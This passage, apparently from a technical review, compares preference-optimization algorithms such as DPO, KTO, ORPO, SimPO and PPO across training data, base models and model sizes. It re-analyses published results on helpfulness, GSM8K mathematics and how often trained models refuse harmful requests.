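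Logistic regression gives a simplified account of how two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. Each preference update moves the student toward the better teacher and away from the worse one. Errors that the teachers share cancel, and their remaining errors are usually unrelated to the student's when the model has many dimensions. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 percent of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70 and 60 percent would improve a student that is 80 percent accurate. A language model is far more complicated, so the proof shows only that the idea is coherent.

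To find out how large the gap must be, they paired Qwen models of seven sizes in all 21 combinations. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses also stopped mattering much once it reached the level of the student model. When the chosen responses came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was much weaker than the student, the gain was smaller than the gap predicted. The student got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, perhaps because DPO reduced the probability of both responses when both were better than what the student could write.

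In both studies, widening an already adequate gap brought little benefit. Chosen responses better than the student's own helped considerably in Pan and colleagues' experiment but very little in Geng and colleagues'. Ivison and colleagues had earlier split UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that wrote the responses. The strong, middle and weak groups produced averages of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, which fits Geng and colleagues' result. However, the weak group included models of very uneven quality, so wider gaps may have made up for worse responses.

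Neither study crossed several preference algorithms with its datasets, but both compared DPO with SFT on chosen responses, and the difference between the two methods depended heavily on the dataset. On Pan and colleagues' best UltraFeedback responses, SFT reached 35.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2, nearly matching DPO's 36.5, although DPO still led by 5 points on truthfulness. Geng and colleagues kept only UltraFeedback responses from models weaker than the one they were training, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. SFT on the chosen responses lowered that model's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO raised it to 64.5. Imitation therefore captures most of the benefit on open-ended questions when the chosen responses are excellent, but improving the model with poor ones requires an algorithm that uses the comparison between chosen and rejected responses.

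### Crossing algorithms with data from another domain

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) crossed a wider range of algorithms with several kinds of training data. They examined what happens when developers have preference data for one domain but want to use the assistant in another. They started from two pretrained base models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. In one of their three tasks, they trained models on human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts, then had them summarise news articles.

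They compared four ways of supplying data. The first used Reddit data for both SFT and preference optimization. The second and third kept the Reddit preferences but used a mixture of Reddit and news data, or news data alone, for SFT. The fourth used "pseudo-labels" for both steps. A larger model wrote a new summary of each news article, which became the chosen response, and the article's original summary became the rejected one.

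The table shows how often a GPT-5 nano judge preferred the Llama model's news summaries to the original ones.

| Algorithm | Reddit only | SFT on both | SFT on news | Pseudo-labelled news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 36.1 | 57.3 | 54.9 | 83.4 |
| DPO | 58.1 | 68.5 | 56.8 | 78.5 |
| KTO | 51.1 | 55.4 | 56.4 | 83.0 |
| ORPO | 35.3 | 57.0 | 57.1 | 82.4 |
| GRPO | 58.8 | 60.7 | 63.1 | 80.2 |

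Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the adaptation data matter more than the algorithm. A variance calculation on the four preference algorithms in the table supports this conclusion, with the data accounting for about 80 percent of the variation, the algorithm for 7 percent and their interaction for 14 percent. But most of the data's share comes from the pseudo-labels. Without the pseudo-label column, the shares are 29 percent for the data, 39 percent for the algorithm and 32 percent for the interaction. ORPO's result of 35.3 percent with Reddit data alone accounts for about two-thirds of the variation that remains. As with Chatbot Arena and safety, the answer depends largely on one unusual condition.

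The pseudo-labels also had an advantage in this test because the judge compared each new summary with the original, and preference training had used those same originals as the rejected examples. SFT did not use the rejected summaries and still reached 83.4 percent, so imitating the larger model was enough to produce the gain.

The larger model's quality explains only part of the improvement, and having examples from the right domain mattered more. When Karouzos and colleagues had the model summarize Reddit posts instead of news, DPO's win rate on news rose from 58.1 to 62.9 percent, compared with 78.5 percent for pseudo-labelled news. With SFT, DPO, KTO and ORPO, a tenth of the pseudo-labelled data gave almost the same results as all of it.

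This success came with a loss of variety that the win rate did not measure. Models trained on pseudo-labels by offline methods gave nearly the same summary each time they attempted an article. They scored 0.07 to 0.08 on semantic diversity, compared with 0.25 for GRPO and 0.46 for SFT on Reddit data. The algorithm therefore influenced how varied the summaries were even when the win rates were similar. About a tenth of the summaries from models trained on pseudo-labels followed a stock pattern beginning "The article discusses", roughly the same rate as the larger model's.

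On the second task, answering cooking questions after training on engineering ones, most results without pseudo-labels were close together. The third task trained the models on preferences about cybercrime requests and tested them on requests about violence and physical harm. Karouzos and colleagues scored safety as the percentage of responses that moderation software did not flag. Pseudo-labels raised the Llama model's score above 95 percent with every algorithm except PPO.

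OLMo 3 was a clear exception to the rule that data matter more than the algorithm. SFT on pseudo-labels brought its safety score on violence requests to 95.6 percent. Continuing with DPO on pseudo-labelled pairs lowered the score to 63.1 percent, while KTO and ORPO kept it above 95. Without pseudo-labels or a separate SFT stage, KTO scored 76.5 percent and DPO 58.1. Changing the algorithm while holding the data fixed could lower this model's safety score by more than 30 points, far more than the average difference between PPO and DPO in the 2024 experiment.

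## Experiments that cross algorithms with base models and sizes

In experiments that vary both the algorithm and the starting model, the starting model usually has the larger effect on an assistant's scores. But much of the difference between starting models exists before preference optimization, and some of it comes from training that their developers did after pretraining. When two pretrained models of similar ability are trained with the same steps and data, the choice of algorithm can matter more than the choice of model.

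### Eight algorithms at four sizes

Li's study, called OXRL after its software, includes about 240 training runs, which took about 235 GPU-hours and cost roughly $700. In the main comparison, Li applied SFT, four offline preference methods and three versions of GRPO to Qwen 2.5 instruct checkpoints with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

All the training data came from GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. The preference pairs consisted of the models' own solutions, while SFT used the dataset's reference solutions. Li then measured the percentage of GSM8K's test problems each model solved, so the main results concern school mathematics, not helpfulness or safety. The table shows the scores under strict answer matching.

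| Algorithm | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO, token-level loss (SGRPO) | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |
| GRPO, sentence-level loss (GSPO) | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – |
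| GRPO, another clipping rule (CISPO) | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – |

SimPO was the worst of the five offline methods at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7B. SFT ranked first at 1.5B and 3B but last at 7B, where it barely improved on the starting model. Li concludes that rankings from small models don't predict results on larger ones. Gorbatovski and colleagues also found an advantage for pairwise losses only on their larger Llama model, although this opened a gap rather than reversing a ranking.

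Unlike the other runs, the 7B runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves memory by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them. To check whether this affected the results, Li repeated three of the 3B runs with LoRA. SFT scored 18.0 percent instead of 18.4, DPO scored 16.0 instead of 14.4, and SimPO scored 6.9 both ways. These differences are smaller than the one between two 3B DPO runs without LoRA that differed only in their seed, which scored 16.5 and 12.4. This makes LoRA an unlikely cause of the reversal but doesn't rule it out, because Li lacked the hardware to train the 7B model in full.

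### Formatting and settings behind the reversal

The 3B model started with a lower score than the 1.5B model, which suggests that the test measured something besides mathematics. Under flexible matching, which doesn't require a particular answer format, the 3B model scored 62.9 percent instead of 10.7. Li published both scores for many of the trained models, using the original runs from before the seed fault was fixed.

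| Algorithm | 1.5B strict | 1.5B flexible | 3B strict | 3B flexible | 7B strict | 7B flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | – | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | – | – | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under flexible matching, SimPO no longer rises to first place. It has the lowest score at 1.5B and 3B and ranks fourth at 7B, behind the other three preference methods. SFT still falls from first to last, but the spread at 7B shrinks from 9.4 points to 4.7.

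The 3B results change even more. Under strict matching, SFT appears to raise the starting model's score by about 7 points. Under flexible matching, SFT, DPO and SimPO all lower the score by 19 to 22 points. A developer who looked only at the strict scores would have kept an SFT model that had become worse at producing correct answers.

Li agrees that formatting drives the reversal and suggests that training without a reference model, as SimPO does, helps a large model learn the format. SimPO's strict score at 7B may also have been higher than its flexible one for another reason. The flexible rule in the evaluation software takes the last number in the response, so a model that gives a correctly formatted answer and then keeps writing can pass the strict test and fail the flexible one.

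SimPO's settings may also have hurt its results on the small models. Li describes the settings for the DPO variants as published defaults, but lists a beta of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.5 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues recommend a beta of 2 to 2.5, at least twenty times as high. Li's gamma is at the bottom of their recommended range, but its effect depends on beta, because SimPO's loss sets a target of $\gamma/\beta$ for how far the chosen response's average log-probability per token should exceed the rejected one's. In Meng and colleagues' runs, this target was between 0.12 and 0.8, so to meet it a typical chosen token had to be 1.1 to 2.2 times as probable as a typical rejected one. Li's settings give a target of 5, or 148 times as probable, which few pairs could reach.

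With such a distant target, SimPO gives nearly equal weight to pairs that the model already ranks well and pairs that it ranks badly. Suppose the chosen response leads by 1 in average log-probability per token. With Li's settings, the sigmoid factor in SimPO's gradient is 0.60, compared with 0.62 for a pair with no lead. With a beta of 2 and a gamma of 1, the same lead lowers the factor from 0.73 to 0.27. Training with Li's settings may therefore have kept pushing apart pairs that were already well separated. But the same settings produced a large strict gain at 7B, so they can't be the whole explanation.

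KTO may also have been at a disadvantage. Li used a learning rate of 1e-6 for every method, but Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually does best with two to ten times DPO's learning rate, and they recommend a default of 5e-6.

### Twenty variants of DPO

Li also trained the 1.5B model with DPO and nineteen DPO variants, using five seeds each. DPO averaged 49.8 percent on GSM8K. ORPO had the highest average, 53.9, followed by DPOP with 53.6. AlphaPO averaged 41.7 and SimPO 38.2.

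Because nineteen comparisons with DPO could produce an apparent winner by chance, Li used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5 percent significance threshold by the number of comparisons and so requires a p-value below 0.0026. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points had a p-value of 0.013 and was therefore not significant. The only significant difference was SimPO's deficit of 11.5 points. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO and compares the result with a 2018 study of image generators, in which most new variants did no better than the original method.

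The test could detect only very large differences, so it doesn't show that the variants are equal. Scores typically varied by about 2 points between seeds. With five seeds per variant and the corrected threshold, a variant would need a true lead of about 7 points to have an 80 percent chance of passing. The paper states that the design had the same chance of detecting a 1-point difference, which is inconsistent with the standard deviations it reports. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval puts ORPO's lead between about 1 and 7 points. With the correction, the interval runs from about −2 to 10, which is consistent with either no advantage or a large one.

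Because of the seed fault, twelve of the twenty variants had exactly the same final training loss for all five seeds. Yet every variant's test scores varied, even though the models always chose the most probable next token. The significance tests are hard to interpret without knowing where that variation came from.

Two variants, SPPO and Cal-DPO, had training losses so high that Li calls their training pathological, but both still scored more than 2 points above DPO. The listed settings also imply only about 150 updates per run. Both facts suggest that the training mostly taught the models how to present an answer, which may be possible with many different loss functions.

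### Effects outside the training task

The differences between algorithms nearly disappeared on other tests. At 1.5B, five methods' scores on GSM8K spanned 19.3 points, from SimPO to the best version of GRPO. The same five scored between 26.5 and 27.0 percent on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder competition problems. This 0.54-point range is smaller than the sampling error of a single score.

Li also averaged scores on three multiple-choice tests of science knowledge and common sense. The trained 1.5B models averaged 59.0 to 59.5 percent, against 59.3 for the starting model, and the trained 7B models averaged 68.4 to 69.1 percent, against 68.9. Li infers that the algorithm matters mainly on the task the model was trained for.

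However, the training barely changed the general scores, so they could reveal little difference between the algorithms. Broader training can have large side effects that vary greatly between algorithms, as Meng and colleagues found in 2024. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on general chat preferences, then tested it on GSM8K, which the training didn't target. The model solved 68.7 percent of the problems before training. Afterwards it solved 67.4 percent with CPO, 49.8 with DPO and 43.9 with R-DPO, a version of DPO that penalises length. Scores for the nine methods they tried differed by up to 23.5 points on GSM8K, but by only 1.6 on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. Meng and colleagues list a chat template mismatch as one possible cause, so formatting may have contributed here as well.

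### Testing the claimed order of effects

Li ranks four factors by their effect on GSM8K results: model size (about 50 points), training paradigm (10), online rather than offline training (9), and loss function (1). Each figure depends heavily on which runs one compares.

| Factor | Claimed effect | A comparison that gives about this figure | Another comparison from the same study |
|---|---|---|---|
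| Model size | 50 points | DPO at 7B against 0.5B: 49.9 | The starting models at those sizes: 56.3 |
| Training paradigm | 10 points | SimPO against SFT at 7B: 9.4 | DPO against SFT at 0.5B: 0 |
| Online or offline | 9 points | SGRPO against DPO at 1.5B: 8.9 | The same two at 0.5B: −1.5 |
| Loss function | 1 point | DPO, IPO and KTO at 1.5B, original runs: 1.2 | The same three plus SimPO at 1.5B, corrected runs: 13.6 |

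The size effect was present before Li's training, since the 7B model started 56 points ahead of the 0.5B model. Li also tested them with different prompts, giving the 0.5B model no worked examples and the 7B model eight.

In Li's experiments, training with the five offline methods raised scores above their starting points by an average of 13 points at 0.5B, 18 at 1.5B and 6 at 7B. The average gain therefore varied by about 12 points across sizes. The gap between the best and worst offline method was 8 points at 0.5B, 16 at 1.5B and 9 at 7B, so size and algorithm affected the gains about equally.

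The 1-point figure for the loss function holds only for a narrow group of methods. DPO, IPO and KTO differed by 1.2 points at 1.5B in the original runs, but by 3.2 after Li fixed the seeds and by 3.6 at 7B. The three versions of GRPO also differ mainly in their loss, and they scored 58.0, 39.6 and 5.2 at 1.5B. The lowest score came from CISPO, whose training had clearly broken down, but the other two still differ by 18 points, twice the claimed effect of online training. The study does support the narrower conclusion that DPO, IPO and KTO gave fairly similar results at every size where Li ran all three.

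### Nine methods on four starting models

In their main experiment, Meng and colleagues (2024) compared the helpfulness of models trained with SimPO, their new method, and with eight other offline methods. They used two pretrained models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the instruct version of each, and searched over several settings for every method.

The two pretrained models were fine-tuned on UltraChat and then trained on UltraFeedback's preference pairs. The two instruct checkpoints were trained without this SFT step, on new pairs. Each checkpoint generated five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and the responses that a small reward model ranked best and worst formed the pair. The base and instruct columns therefore differ in their preference data as well as their starting models. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

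| Method | Mistral base | Llama 3 base | Mistral instruct | Llama 3 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 8.4 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 26.0 |
| RRHF | 11.6 | 12.1 | 25.3 | 31.3 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 12.3 | 24.1 | 26.9 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 18.2 | 26.8 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 14.4 | 20.3 | 35.6 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 10.8 | 23.8 | 28.9 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 14.2 | 24.5 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 12.2 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
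| R-DPO | 17.4 | 17.6 | 27.3 | 41.1 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 22.0 | 32.1 | 44.7 |
| Spread across the nine methods | 11.7 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 17.8 |

The best and worst methods were an average of 13 points apart on the same starting model, while the best and worst starting models were an average of 21 points apart with the same method. Across the 36 trained models, the starting model accounted for 80 percent of the variance, the method for 16 percent and their interaction for 4 percent.

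Those shares change sharply if we include only the two pretrained models, which were trained on the same SFT data and preference pairs. The method then accounts for 94 percent of the variation and the starting model for 2 percent. Averaged over the nine methods, Llama 3 scored 14.9 percent and Mistral 14.0. Even without SimPO, the paper's own method, the best and worst methods differ by more than 7 points on each model. This shows that the starting model isn't always the larger influence, but not that pretraining is unimportant, because Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B happened to do about equally well on this test.

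Most of the starting model's 80 percent share thus comes from the difference between base and instruct models. Preference optimization raised the win rate by an average of 5.6 points on the Mistral base model and by 8.3 to 8.7 points in the other three settings. The instruct checkpoints finished far ahead mainly because they started with much higher win rates. The experiment can't separate the effect of their developers' earlier training from that of the new preference pairs, and neither is a property of the pretrained model.

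The reported differences between methods may also be too large. SimPO led DPO by 3.8 points on the Llama 3 base model in this study, but by only 0.9 in Gorbatovski and colleagues' later comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. ORPO finished near the bottom on Llama in this study but at the top in the later one, where it had a tunable beta.

### When the model changes the gain from training

Another 2024 experiment, by Ethayarajh and colleagues, shows that preference optimization itself can work better on some pretrained models than on others. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and the original Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion, all on the same mixture of human preference datasets. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with the preferred responses in the test data, many of them written by people.

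DPO and the offline version of PPO beat two older methods by a statistically significant margin only on models with at least 13 billion parameters. Of the four methods, only these two won at least half of their comparisons, and only on the 13B and 30B Llama models. A researcher who tested only the smaller models would have found little reason to use preference optimization.

The difference between KTO and DPO depended on the model family. When Ethayarajh and colleagues skipped SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, and significantly so at 7B and 30B. On Pythia, there was no significant difference. The researchers suggest that the advantage appears only above a minimum model capacity. Parameter count can't be the full explanation, since the largest Pythia model was bigger than the smallest Llama.

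How much SFT contributes also depends on both the model and the algorithm that follows it. The 13B and 30B Llama models did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO, whereas DPO without SFT tended to produce long, rambling responses and invented conversations.

KTO's advantage over DPO in mathematics also depended on the base model. Ethayarajh and colleagues used UltraFeedback to train an SFT model built from Mistral 7B, which scored 53.5 percent on GSM8K with KTO and 40.0 percent with DPO. Meng and colleagues found a similar lead for KTO on their own Mistral SFT model, 38.5 to 21.8 percent. On their Llama 3 SFT model, with the same preference data, the lead almost disappeared, at 39.0 to 38.7 percent.

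Differences like these make it risky to use the same settings on every model. Based on later tests on UltraFeedback, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a beta of 0.05 to 0.1 for KTO on Llama 3 8B, 0.25 on its instruct version and 0.5 on Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct. A fixed beta of 0.1 would suit the first model much better than the last, so a difference that seems to come from the model could come from the choice of beta.

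### Five pretrained models, two algorithms and five kinds of data

A study in Chinese crosses more factors than any of these. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) generate preference data from a list of university subjects. Language models write the prompts and responses, and GPT-4 judges the pairs. To test the data, they train five pretrained models: Qwen 2.5 at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

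The researchers took two SFT checkpoints of each model, one trained on the best of seven open datasets and one on the new data. They trained every checkpoint with DPO and with PPO on each of three preference datasets: Huozi-RLHF, Chinese-DPO-Pairs and the new one. The tables list ten checkpoints, which gives 60 final models, although the text mentions twelve checkpoints. They tested the final models on AlignBench, a set of Chinese questions on which a judge model scores each response out of 10.

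The following averages and variance shares are calculated from the published scores, with GPT-4o as the judge. Each average covers all the models that share the listed feature.

| Factor | Lowest average | Highest average | Spread | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Llama 3.1 8B, 4.53 | Qwen 2.5 14B, 6.47 | 1.9 | 70% |
| SFT data | open datasets, 5.12 | new data, 5.64 | 0.5 | 10% |
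| Preference data | Huozi-RLHF, 5.16 | new data, 5.70 | 0.5 | 8% |
| Algorithm | PPO, 5.32 | DPO, 5.44 | 0.1 | 0.5% |

Interactions account for the remaining 12 percent. DPO's small lead may come from how the researchers chose checkpoints to test. They used scores from GPT-4o to choose the DPO checkpoints and scores from another judge, DeepSeek-V3, to choose the PPO checkpoints. When DeepSeek-V3 also judges the final test, PPO leads by 0.01 points.

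Algorithms that differ negligibly on average can still differ widely in particular cases. With Chinese-DPO-Pairs as the preference data, the Llama checkpoint trained with open SFT data scored 4.55 with DPO and 3.66 with PPO, while the corresponding Qwen 3B checkpoint scored 4.99 with DPO and 5.55 with PPO. There was only one run per combination, so chance may account for some of these differences.

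The pretrained model's large share depends partly on the language of the test. Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 5.33, well above Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which have nearly three times as many parameters. Jin and colleagues think this is because Llama and Gemma saw much less Chinese text in pretraining. A test in English might have shown smaller differences. AlignBench rewards reasoning and good writing in Chinese, so these results reflect a pretrained model's competence more than its willingness to follow instructions or decline harmful requests.

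The benefit of the new SFT data also depended on the model. Switching to it from open data raised the average score by 1.2 points on Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.4 on Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.1 on Gemma.

### Effects of the last text in pretraining

Two starting models that look alike can also respond differently to the same preference training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, and trained several copies of it, each on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text. One copy read ordinary web text, and another read safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and critiques of those drafts. Every copy then had the same SFT.

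After SFT, the web copy refused 89.5 percent of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2 percent. DPO on UltraFeedback then lowered the web copy's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the safety copy's by only 24.0, averaged over three seeds. GRPO on an arithmetic task lowered the web copy's rate by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1. Both copies learned the arithmetic equally well, so weaker learning doesn't explain the safety copy's smaller drop on that task. Neither the preference data nor the arithmetic task was chosen to affect safety.

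The order of the training text also mattered. DPO lowered a copy's refusal rate by an average of 20.9 points across three tests when the copy had been trained on web text and then safety text, and by 35.9 points when the order was reversed. Lu and colleagues also found that training on safety text helped preserve refusals in a Pythia model, although the copies there were less closely matched before DPO.

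The protection shrank as the extra text became a smaller part of pretraining. It was 9.1 points at the 49-billion-token checkpoint, 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion, where the 500 million extra tokens were about 0.01 percent of the total. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests that looked risky, and a separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how much harmful content the two copies produced. The late safety text therefore more clearly preserved a general tendency to refuse than an ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

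## Comparisons of safety on the same base and data

The choice of algorithm can matter much more for safety than it usually does for helpfulness. In one experiment, models trained on the same data with four different algorithms rarely complied with harmful requests like those in training, but their compliance rates on a set of unfamiliar harmful requests ranged from 0.4 to 50 percent. Other experiments have found much smaller differences, mainly when the starting model already refused most harmful requests.

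### Four algorithms on familiar and unfamiliar requests

Janiak and colleagues ran SFT on LLaMA-7B with ordinary instructions and no safety examples. For preference optimization, they combined 9,686 pairs of responses to ordinary instructions with 10,796 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Each safety pair had one response labeled safe and one labeled unsafe. They trained models directly on this mixture with DPO, KTO and ORPO, and used it to train a reward model for PPO. They also tried best-of-16 sampling, which generates 16 responses from the SFT model and keeps the one that PPO's reward model scores highest.

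They tested every model on new prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and on two datasets not used in training: 700 prompts from BeaverTails, which comes from the same research group as PKU-SafeRLHF, and 1,000 from DataAdvisor. The table shows each model's false acceptance rate (the percentage of harmful requests it complied with) at a sampling temperature of 0.1.

| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
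|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 |
| SFT, best of 16 | 13.3 | 54.0 | 88.1 |
| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| Spread across the four algorithms | 5.5 | 26.4 | 49.7 |

Raising the temperature to 1.0 changed little. At that temperature, PPO failed on 2.0 percent of DataAdvisor requests, DPO on 2.4, KTO on 34.3 and ORPO on 45.8. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is at most 1.6 points, so the choice of prompts can't explain why KTO and ORPO failed so much more often than PPO and DPO. But the paper reports no repeated training runs.

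The judge compared each response with a reference answer. For the two unfamiliar sets, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the references and people corrected them. Stricter references might have raised every model's failure rate on those sets, but they are unlikely to have created a 50-point gap between PPO and ORPO.

None of the algorithms achieved safety by refusing everything. At the low temperature, they all declined fewer than 2.5 percent of harmless requests. However, these requests were everyday instructions rather than questions that only sound dangerous, so the test is a weak measure of excessive caution.

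### Why the familiar test hid the gap

The SFT model complied with only 17 percent of the familiar requests, so any two algorithms that improved on it had to finish within 17 points of each other. On DataAdvisor, the gap could have been as large as 91 points.

Measuring each algorithm by the share of the SFT model's failures it removed partly corrects for this. On the familiar requests, DPO removed 89 percent of the failures, KTO 74, PPO 65 and ORPO 57. On the unfamiliar DataAdvisor requests, PPO removed more than 99 percent, DPO 97, KTO 59 and ORPO 45. KTO and ORPO were only somewhat less effective on DataAdvisor by this measure, but they still left many failures there because the SFT model had complied with almost every request.

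The starting rates don't fully explain PPO's improvement, because PPO overtook KTO. A developer choosing between the two models on the familiar test would have picked KTO, which complied with 37 percent of DataAdvisor's requests, compared with 0.4 percent for PPO. New prompts from the training dataset probably share many topics and phrasings with the training pairs, so a model can do well on them without having learned a general tendency to refuse.

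The best-of-16 results help explain why PPO did so well. At temperature 1.0, the SFT model complied with 91.3 percent of DataAdvisor's requests. If its 16 responses to a request were independent, all of them would comply $0.913^{16}$, or 23 percent, of the time, and a perfect selector would fail only in those cases. Best-of-16 sampling failed 73.9 percent of the time. PPO failed on just 2.0 percent of requests after training with the same reward model, so the reward model must have scored refusals higher at least fairly often. The SFT model probably complied with many requests on all 16 attempts, leaving no refusal to select. PPO can overcome this because rewarding refusals on some requests makes refusals more likely on others.

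Raheja and Pochhi recommend PPO when the preference data cover few of the relevant cases, which fits PPO's result on DataAdvisor. But coverage can't explain the whole pattern, because DPO learned only from stored pairs and came within about 2 points of PPO, while KTO and ORPO learned from the same pairs and did far worse. Whether the loss is pairwise or pointwise doesn't explain it either, since DPO and ORPO are both pairwise. Janiak and colleagues suggest that ORPO's SFT term limited how well its safety training generalised, but that wouldn't explain KTO's result, because KTO has no such term.

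### Settings that could have widened the gap

The algorithms' settings are another possible explanation, especially for KTO. Janiak and colleagues used a beta of 0.5 for KTO and 0.1 for DPO, with a learning rate of 1e-6 for both. KTO's loss depends on beta times the log-ratio, so with a beta five times as large, a fifth of the change in log-probability gives the same loss. This probably kept the KTO model closer to an SFT checkpoint that complied with most unfamiliar requests. KTO might have done much better with the higher learning rate that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend and the smaller beta they suggest for Llama 3 8B.

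The researchers tuned only PPO. They adjusted its KL penalty to keep the divergence from the reference model below 6, because larger divergences sharply increased false refusals on the evaluation set. PPO's good balance between the two kinds of error is therefore partly due to tuning. ORPO had a learning rate of 8e-6 and a weight of 0.5 on its preference term, five times the weight that Hong and colleagues used for Mistral 7B, so too low a weight is unlikely to explain its poor result.

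The test was also unusually demanding because the SFT data contained no safety examples, so the model had to learn refusal almost entirely from preference optimization. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that this is not standard practice but argue that it shows more clearly what the alignment methods contribute. Including refusals in SFT would give every algorithm a safer starting point. LLaMA-7B also dates from 2023, and newer base models may generalise better from the same preference pairs. The experiment shows that four plausible training set-ups can differ greatly in safety, but it does not show how much of the difference would remain if all four were tuned equally.

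The models also differed in how they refused. Janiak and colleagues measured how often a correct refusal came with constructive guidance at least as good as the reference answer's. At temperature 1.0, this rate was lower on DataAdvisor than on the familiar requests by 19 points for DPO, 34 for PPO, 54 for ORPO and 63 for KTO. They link DPO's advantage to its long responses, which also made it less concise on ordinary questions.

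### An earlier comparison of PPO and DPO

PPO and DPO also behaved alike in an experiment that measured more than refusal. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained LLaMA-7B and three Pythia models on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each base model, they ran SFT once on the chosen responses, then applied PPO and DPO separately to the resulting checkpoint.

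PPO and DPO moved the models in the same direction on four of the five measures. The models failed to recognise 56.8 percent of morally wrong actions before training, 38.3 percent after PPO and 40.3 percent after DPO. Agreement with stereotypes rose from below 40 percent to above 80 percent with either algorithm. Accuracy on a truthfulness test fell by an average of 25 percent, and leaks of private information rose by 12 percent. Toxicity, the fifth measure, hardly changed.

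SFT caused most of the change in stereotyping and truthfulness, while preference optimization caused most of the increase in privacy leaks. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn from helpfulness data to agree with users and comply with their requests. The wording of the tests supports a simpler version of this explanation, in which the model becomes more inclined to answer "yes" to anything. In the stereotype test, the model had to say whether it agreed with a biased statement, and in the ethics test, it had to say whether a wrong action was wrong. Answering "yes" more often would make the model look worse on the first test and better on the second.

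The similarity between PPO and DPO is also weaker evidence than it appears. On the two largest models, both algorithms used a learning rate of 2e-8, a fiftieth of the rate Janiak and colleagues used for DPO. With such small updates, the two algorithms are unlikely to produce very different results. Still, PPO and DPO also finished close together in the 2025 experiment, where learning rates were much higher and behaviour changed more overall.

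### Four algorithms on models that already refuse

The differences between algorithms were much smaller in an experiment that started from models already trained as assistants. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new training method and included DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO among its baselines. All four were being compared with the new method, so the researchers had no obvious reason to favour any one of them.

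Researchers trained four assistants on harmful questions in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. GPT-4o wrote a safe response and a harmful one for each question. The researchers gave every algorithm the same amount of data and searched over the same two batch sizes and five learning rates. They then tested the assistants on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages, and counted a response as a failure if it was unsafe or invalid (nonsensical or irrelevant).

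The Qwen models failed on more than 94 percent of the Swahili requests, which Qin and colleagues attribute mainly to invalid responses. The table therefore averages the failure rate over the other nine languages, calculated from the published scores. Spreads were calculated before rounding.

| Starting model | Before training | DPO | KTO | ORPO | SimPO | Spread across algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
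| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 11.5 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 13.5 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 10.9 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 20.9 | 18.1 | 17.2 | 16.4 | 17.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 15.8 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.8 |

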